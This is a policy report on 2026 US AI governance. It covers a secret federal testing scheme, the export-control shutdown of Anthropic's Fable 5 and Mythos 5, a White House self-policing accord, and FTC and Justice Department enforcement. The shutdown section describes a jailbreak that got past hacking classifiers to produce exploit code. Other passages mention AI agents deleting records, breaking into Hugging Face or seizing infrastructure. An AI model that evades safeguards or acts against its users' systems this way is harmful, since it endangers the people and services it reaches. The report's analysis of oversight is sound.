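People who disagree about how much regulation AI needs have criticised the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" in comments to Fortune (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know its contents. The libertarian Cato Institute also objected in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026).

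There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, which makes high scores less meaningful. A published list of hacking tasks might also show attackers where models are most useful. But neither reason applies to the rules about who may see a model, how long a review lasts or who chooses the trusted partners. The order requires the tests to be classified, but it leaves the White House free to publish the framework. Keeping these rules secret also favours the companies taking part in the discussions, because a smaller developer can't prepare for a process it hasn't seen.

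Critics also disagree about whether the scheme is really voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, said the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, by contrast, told Fortune (2026) that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) similarly described the order as a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

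The label is one source of pressure, since the NSA can assess a model whether or not its developer wants an assessment. Christopher Koopman, head of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, pointed out that being labelled "isn't voluntary at all", Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The developer may not learn the result, because the order tells agencies to share assessments only "as appropriate". But the NSA would have difficulty testing a closed model before release without the developer's help, so Koopman's objection applies mainly to models that are already available.

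Sanders and Thierer could both be partly right. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A company with large federal contracts may feel it has no choice but to take part, while one with little to lose can ignore the scheme. The scheme therefore offers the least protection against developers who are unwilling to cooperate. The burden on a company also depends on its relations with the administration, which is hard to justify if the aim is to find dangerous models.

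The order's defenders can reply that a voluntary scheme was available at once, while Congress had passed nothing. The scheme gives the government a chance to see some models early, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this could reveal vulnerabilities sooner. This is a reasonable defence of the order as a temporary measure, but a less persuasive reason to avoid a statute, which could require the same access from unwilling companies.

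Officials also disagreed about whether the NSA-led process was necessary. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal report, some thought CAISI already did the work that the order was giving to other agencies. The order does not name CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role. The new process covers only hacking, while CAISI also works on biology and chemistry. Transformer reported in July that CAISI was expected to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards, but the publication had also found that CAISI's tests of Anthropic's models had little effect on the decision to impose export controls on them.

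CAISI's position was still unsettled in November. It had no permanent director, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to Trump could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a president interested in the tests is more likely to fund them and has more reason to care about the results. If CAISI still published its evaluations, outsiders could at least look for signs of interference.

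## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to restrict its two most capable models, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone. The department used export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive American goods and know-how away from foreign rivals. The controls lasted 18 days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

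### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made Anthropic the first American company to be labelled a supply chain risk.

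Federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked these measures in March. Fortune (2026) reported that she wrote that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and that the measures seemed designed to punish the company. On 27 August she ruled that the label was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). MeriTalk notes that the Pentagon can still drop Anthropic by lawful means. A second case was pending in a Washington appeals court at the time of the ruling, according to Fortune (2026).

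### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of approved organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Fable's safety depended heavily on these classifiers.

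Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

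Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for all users.

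Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday. By then more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). White House officials first said they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought this might be impossible, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

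On 26 June Lutnick allowed about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed under the controls. He withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company promised the government early access to some future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Officials did not say which of these steps persuaded them, but they accepted much less than the guarantee they had first demanded.

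### How export law reached an online model

Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or "technology" abroad. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as the design of a machine part. The department applied this law to Anthropic's models in four steps:

1. It cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
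2. It invoked a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Under that regulation, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public comment period that usually comes before a new rule.
3. It included "deemed exports". If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, letting a Canadian engineer in San Francisco read a restricted design counts as sending the design to Canada. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under this rule.
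4. It treated online access to a model as a release of technology.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. People who use Fable online send it a request and receive an answer, but the model stays on its servers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider doesn't hand over the source code or technology behind it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that companies still relied on those opinions. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

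The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

| What the government controls | Who loses access | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly foreign employees who can reach the files | Best, since the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who could get those answers | Arguable, if the answers count as "technology" |
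| All use of the running model | Every foreign user | Worst, given the department's earlier opinions |

Lutnick's letter covered all use. Rozenshtein thought the department could defend such a broad ban only as a precaution, by showing that the safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The letter also applied to every country, although the military-intelligence regulation names particular ones. A court would probably have been more receptive to a narrower order, limited to the weights or to users in those countries.

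### Why a ban on foreigners affected everyone

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A billing address or internet connection can suggest where someone is, but not their citizenship. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because a ban on deemed exports also covers foreign nationals in the United States.

Business customers made this harder because many connect Claude to their own tools through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a company's software could automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. Anthropic would have needed its customers to check their own staff and contractors as well.

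The order took effect immediately, and any mistake could have led to prosecution. With more time, Anthropic could have verified some American customers and kept serving them. Dean Ball, who had led the drafting of Trump's AI Action Plan, predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use the company's models, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The partial release on 26 June avoided the need for citizenship checks by listing approved organisations and letting their foreign employees use Mythos 5 too.

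### Notice, evidence and appeal

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Administration officials say the company dismissed their concerns, and David Sacks, the former AI czar, said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Part of the disagreement may be over what "refused" means. Amodei could have declined to withdraw the models, as Lau and colleagues report he did, while still being willing to repair them.

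Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos. Anthropic therefore knew the government might use this power, but had little time to respond to the complaint about Fable.

The letter mentioned the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, but it gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

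The letter explained how to apply for a licence. But Anthropic would have had to apply to the department that had just imposed the ban, and the letter would remain in force "until further notice", as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. The 2018 act also exempts export-control decisions from the usual law on court review of government agencies, so a challenger has to argue mainly that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

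Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and American legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government over the order in Washington on 23 June. It said the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It also argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion dropped the case after access returned, so no court decided whether the order was legal. In comments published by Spencer Fane, Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said every company that builds on American AI still faced the same threat of arbitrary disruption.

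### The administration's security case

The administration had a serious reason to act quickly. Anthropic had said that the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and Fable gave a very large number of people access to a model with those skills behind filters. If the filters didn't work, waiting weeks for a full evaluation could have allowed a lot of damage. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and described the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

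Accounts differ on how dangerous this jailbreak was. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says it repeated the tests on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. It says every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an attack. The R Street Institute quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings as saying that Amazon's team had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI".

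The public evidence favours Anthropic on this jailbreak. The company was testing its own product and had a strong financial interest in the result, but it named the models it used, and the government published nothing in reply. Officials may have had classified evidence of something worse.

A nationality rule was also a strange response to a jailbreak. An American criminal could use the same technique, while the order's terms shut out allied governments that wanted the models to protect their own systems. Helen Toner of the research centre CSET called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The general shutdown addressed the jailbreak better than a ban limited to the order's terms would have, because it also cut off American users.

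Export controls made more sense as a response to another concern, who had access to Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that suspicions about a China-linked group were part of the reason for the order, but Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

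The Pentagon dispute made some people doubt all of these explanations. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to expel the company. Sacks denied any connection, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated". There is no direct evidence that officials acted out of revenge. But they reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities, and because they published no reasons, outsiders couldn't check whether Anthropic's models were different.

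### Who made the decision

Bessent took Jassy's call because he had been leading the government's response to Mythos, but the Treasury had no legal power to restrict a model. Lutnick had that power, so he issued the order. The NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released, according to the Post. Trump agreed with the concerns before his team acted, PBS reported. Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, joined the talks on 15 June, and officials scheduled meetings between Anthropic and both the CIA and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Sacks gave the most detailed public defence of the decision, although he was no longer AI czar.

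No law put any of these people in charge of the whole problem. The order still came about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, but the lack of a designated lead caused more trouble afterwards, when Anthropic had to work out whom it needed to satisfy and how. A company can't easily design a safeguard to meet the standard suggested by a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who told Axios that, if perfect protection against jailbreaks was impossible, the solution might be a change of attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

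It is also unclear whose technical judgment the order relied on. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that job belonged to CAISI, the department's testing office, S&P Global (2026) reported. But Transformer found that CAISI's tests had little effect on the decision. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the protections that the order treated as inadequate.

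Kessler also said that other departments did not review the order, because an "is informed" letter doesn't require the sign-off that a licence application does. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review those applications. The State Department might have pointed out that allies were losing a tool for cyber defence. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out that the order also clashed with a programme Trump created in July 2025 to promote American AI abroad. An official with legal responsibility for frontier AI might still have ordered the shutdown, but Congress and the company would have known whom to ask about it.

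### Demands for a clear process

Many of the order's critics wanted the government to have some power over dangerous models. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it later developed this position in a draft bill. The company had an interest in limiting a power that had just been used against it, but it had taken this position earlier, when Amodei called for such a power days before the letter arrived.

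Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the government must be able to block advanced AI in extraordinary situations but had to protect such decisions from "impulse and political favoritism", according to MeriTalk. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest models, with no law, process or oversight.

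Ball complained that the government's requirements for approval "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". He was about to join OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, so he was not defending his future employer's product. But OpenAI also had reason to want predictable rules, because it was about to release GPT-5.6.

Four House members asked for the missing standards on 18 June. They were Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both California Democrats, and the Republicans Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida. Their letter to Lutnick, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), contained twelve questions. Among other things, they wanted to know:

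- whether other models had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them against the same standard;
- whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem before the order;
- whether the department had followed the process of consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies;
- what would persuade the government to restore access, and who would decide.

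Answers to these questions would help every developer, including those with no connection to Anthropic, because a company can't prepare for an order without knowing what ability or what kind of jailbreak will trigger one.

Anthropic began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft considers how much ability a technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale would make such arguments easier to test, but companies that profit from releasing models are writing it, and nothing obliges the government to use it.

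Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government also lacked proportionate remedies, such as ordering Anthropic to block the reported technique by a deadline or to limit Fable's coding features while it did so. Export-control law is poorly suited to such orders because it regulates who may receive a technology rather than how safely a company designs it.

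Kessler told Congress in July that he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models. When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary June order, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. OpenAI had already accepted limits without receiving a letter like Anthropic's. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the White House's request.

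## The White House accord and enforcement under existing law

Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, three months after the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic. The companies agreed to monitor their own models and let outsiders assess the monitoring. Trump called this "tremendous self-policing", according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

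The accord created no new regulator or penalty, but a company that breaks a public promise may still have to answer to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a prosecutor or a court. The case for leaving oversight to companies and existing law therefore depends on how precise the promises are and how well those bodies can enforce them.

### What the companies signed

The signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

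Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems.
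2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. They acknowledged that it may "over time" make sense to turn the four layers into law. NEPM notes that some companies were already doing parts of this. The accord may therefore have changed less at those companies than the ceremony made it seem.

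### What the accord leaves open

The accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or provide a way to measure either, as the AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky points out in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. It also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Unlike financial auditors, who check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, AI auditors under the accord would have to check controls against standards that the companies are still writing.

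Each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the board committee. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings, show them to the government or delay a release because of them. Board oversight may also be weak where one person controls the company. Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can vote out directors who challenge him.

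A signatory that breaks the accord faces no automatic consequences. Asked whether it was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding." The administration could still pressure the company through contracts or export controls, as it had done with Anthropic, but the accord gives it no new power to do so.

A former official of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, criticised the accord's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The official said a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise. This criticism is mostly right, but the accord ends with a firmer statement that the companies "are committed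 to doing this".

The promises became more specific on 3 December, when White House officials met the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

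The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. But a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor with little access to its models. The dates also come from a White House statement, which would be weaker evidence against a company in court than a promise the company had published itself.

### The 2023 voluntary commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, made similar voluntary commitments at the White House under President Biden in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The 2026 accord has fewer signatories and lacks two large developers, Amazon and Microsoft.

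The 2023 commitments were also more detailed than the accord. Companies promised to test models internally and externally for dangerous abilities before release, to protect unreleased model weights, to publish what their models could and couldn't do, and to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. The accord adds board oversight and a regular audit of each company's controls.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched the 2023 commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

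The study could only count what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent security might score zero because it kept the details secret, so the figures probably understate how much the companies did. But the figures also show that, two years later, outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its promise. Outsiders could have the same problem with the accord, because its audit reports go to company boards.

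### How a broken promise could become an FTC case

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC has used it against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency could treat a false claim about AI safety similarly.

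Suppose a signatory tells customers on its website that an independent auditor regularly checks its safety controls. In March 2027 it dismisses the auditor to keep a release on schedule, but leaves the claim on the website. In June one of its agents deletes a customer's records. A case could go like this:

1. The FTC has to find out. The customer or a former employee might complain, but the accord doesn't require the company to report that the audits have stopped.
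2. FTC staff send a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it.
3. To prove deception, the FTC must show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was important enough to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.
4. The FTC might also argue that dismissing the auditor was unfair, which doesn't require a false claim. It would have to show that the practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that its benefits didn't outweigh.
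5. The commissioners vote on whether to bring a case. The company might settle by accepting a consent order, which could ban similar claims and require outside assessments for up to 20 years.
6. If the company later violates the order, the FTC can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

A first violation of Section 5 usually brings no fine, so a company might decide that an early release is worth the risk. Repeat violations can be very expensive. Facebook accepted an FTC order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it, but those seven years are much longer than the commercial life of a frontier model.

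The case would be harder if the company had only signed the accord and never made the claim on its website. The company could argue that a belief about what companies "should" do is an opinion. The FTC would probably rely on the accord's firmer closing sentence, but it would still have to show that customers knew about the accord and cared about it.

If the company had instead announced in March that it was ending the audits, the FTC would have little basis for a deception claim about later sales, because customers would have known the truth. Deception law can stop a company from misrepresenting its precautions, but it can't require the company to take any. The FTC could still try to prove unfairness, but that requires evidence of actual or likely harm.

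### The FTC's investigation

The FTC disclosed an investigation of the AI industry on 30 September, the day after the companies signed the accord. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), an official told Reuters that the investigation covered Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents involving their agents. The accord relies on outside evaluators like METR, so the inquiry could show how much access they get.

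On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The marketing materials would help the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

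By 26 October the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. In documents for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how its models are designed. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company also expected "disproportionate government scrutiny" to continue. The FTC had announced no formal action against either company as of 4 November, and an investigation doesn't mean that anyone broke the law.

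FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, also a vice chair of the White House task force, thinks existing law can cover these incidents. In September he said that logs showed the agents had followed instructions, and suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests cause harm. Ferguson has also warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

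An FTC case over the Hugging Face break-in would be less straightforward than the example above. Section 5 protects consumers, and Hugging Face was attacked as an outsider, regardless of what OpenAI had told its customers. The FTC could argue that OpenAI misled customers about its safeguards, but that case would concern marketing and only indirectly the break-in.

The agency's priorities can also change quickly. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* describes a policy of pursuing false claims about AI while cutting back on cases about what AI products can do. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 consent order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* describes the decision as unusual because Rytr hadn't petitioned for it. Ferguson had opposed the original case because it relied on what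 users might do with the tool. A future commission could also cancel an order against a frontier developer.

### Criminal law and the Justice Department's task force

Breaking the accord isn't a crime, but lying about compliance could be. An executive could be prosecuted for making a false statement if they knowingly told federal officials that the company had hired an auditor when it hadn't. Misleading investors about safety controls could also be securities fraud. Prosecuting a company for a break-in by its agent would be harder if nobody at the company intended it.

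Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, which the Justice Department announced on 5 November. The National Law Review describes its six duties:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- prevent investigations by different offices from conflicting;
- recommend enforcement priorities;
- act as the department's main contact with the White House's Super Intelligence Force;
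- take over the work of the department's earlier AI task force and coordinate the civil cases it brings;
- write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance measures, and advise on legislation.

Two of Blanche's officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, co-chair the group. Its members come from the FBI, the Solicitor General's office, an advisory committee of US attorneys, and the antitrust, civil, criminal, fraud and national security divisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. None of these bodies specialises in testing frontier models, so prosecutors would probably need outside help with technical evidence.

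The task force works alongside the White House group but belongs to the Justice Department, whose lawyers can bring cases. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before opening AI investigations, bringing charges or settling, except in an emergency. The memorandum doesn't appear to require the task force's approval, but the National Law Review warns that the extra step could slow investigations and give defence lawyers another place to make their case.

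The memorandum is mainly about people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents, criminal organisations and fraudsters, but the guidance on compliance could matter to developers. Prosecutors already consider a company's internal controls when they decide whether to charge it. If the new guidance treated the accord's four layers as good practice, a signatory that ignored them could find it harder to get leniency.

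The task force also has conflicting aims. It inherits the cases and staff of the group responsible for challenging state AI laws, which CBS News covered in *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. It could therefore prosecute a fraudster who uses AI while the department tries to overturn a state law that applies to the AI's developer.

### Lawsuits

Private plaintiffs and states can sue without waiting for the federal government. A California legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on the day of the accord, according to Nautilus. Two weeks later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports. The states' case concerns harm to minors who use ChatGPT.

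The accord might help someone suing a developer for negligence. Courts often consider an industry's own standards when they decide what reasonable care requires. A company that had signed a statement calling these controls "critical to ensuring a safe future" would struggle to argue that they were unnecessary. But a company that had followed the accord could use the same statement in its defence, even if the controls were weak. Lawsuits would still not solve the general problems of hidden incidents and harms too large for a company to pay for.

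Existing antitrust law could also discourage cooperation on safety, because it restricts agreements between competitors. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the signatories' meetings on standards could raise similar concerns. Agreeing how to test models is probably easier to defend than agreeing when to release them, but companies may avoid useful discussions because they aren't sure what the law allows.

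### The dispute over self-policing

Supporters think the accord allows for safety work without holding back innovation. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NEPM that the accord leaves room for innovation, including better ways to make models safe. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start".

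Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model, so it helps that companies can change the agreement in a meeting. Like the June order on testing, the agreement also didn't have to wait for Congress. But these advantages are better arguments for keeping the technical details flexible than for making the audits optional.

Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NEPM that reducing the risks would take strong legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers. Two weeks before signing, Amodei had himself called for regulation of all American frontier developers. At the White House, he said that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

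Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, is less alarmed than many critics but also wants binding rules. In The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, published before the accord, he dismissed talk of human extinction as "over the top" but worried that groups of AI agents could take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. He wanted Congress to put safety protocols into law by the end of the year. Gatz (2026) reports in *Warner Warns AI Risks ‘No Longer Theoretical’* that, on the day of the accord, Warner said renaming AI "super intelligence" did nothing to address whether the technology was advancing faster than its safeguards.

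Warner declined to back a bipartisan Senate bill as the first step because much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said. His objection applies even more strongly to the FTC and the courts, which usually act after someone has broken a promise or suffered harm. The threat of a case can make companies more careful beforehand, but if an AI agent shut down a hospital, an FTC order would come too late to help the patients.

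## Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

Nobody held the title of AI czar for six months after David Sacks gave it up in March 2026, and several departments shared the work without a coordinator. In October Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, who had been director of national intelligence for two months.

Clayton also chairs a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It has no known legal powers over AI companies, so its influence depends on Trump's support and on the powers its members have in their other jobs.

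### How Trump chose Clayton

On 19 September 2026 Trump announced on social media that he would create an "AI Force" and soon name a new czar. Curi reports that the announcement surprised his advisers. Trump said he wanted to "cherish" AI and deal with its harms through the existing criminal justice system, and he invited "High I.Q." people to apply for the czar's job.

Trump modelled the idea on the Space Force, the military branch he launched in his first term. But Congress created the Space Force by law, and the military could transfer in thousands of people who already worked on space. Curi points out that far fewer federal employees work only on AI. A comparable AI agency would have needed a new law and a lot of hiring, and Trump settled for a task force of officials who kept their existing jobs.

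Two days after the post, Curi named five people to watch for the czar's job. Two of them became vice chairs of the task force.

| Candidate | Position in September 2026 | Background | Announced role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | First employee of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Vice chair |
| Sriram Krishnan | Former White House AI adviser | Also worked at Andreessen Horowitz | None |
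| Chamath Palihapitiya | Investor and chief executive of the company 8090 | Former Facebook executive; co-hosts *All-In* with Sacks | None |
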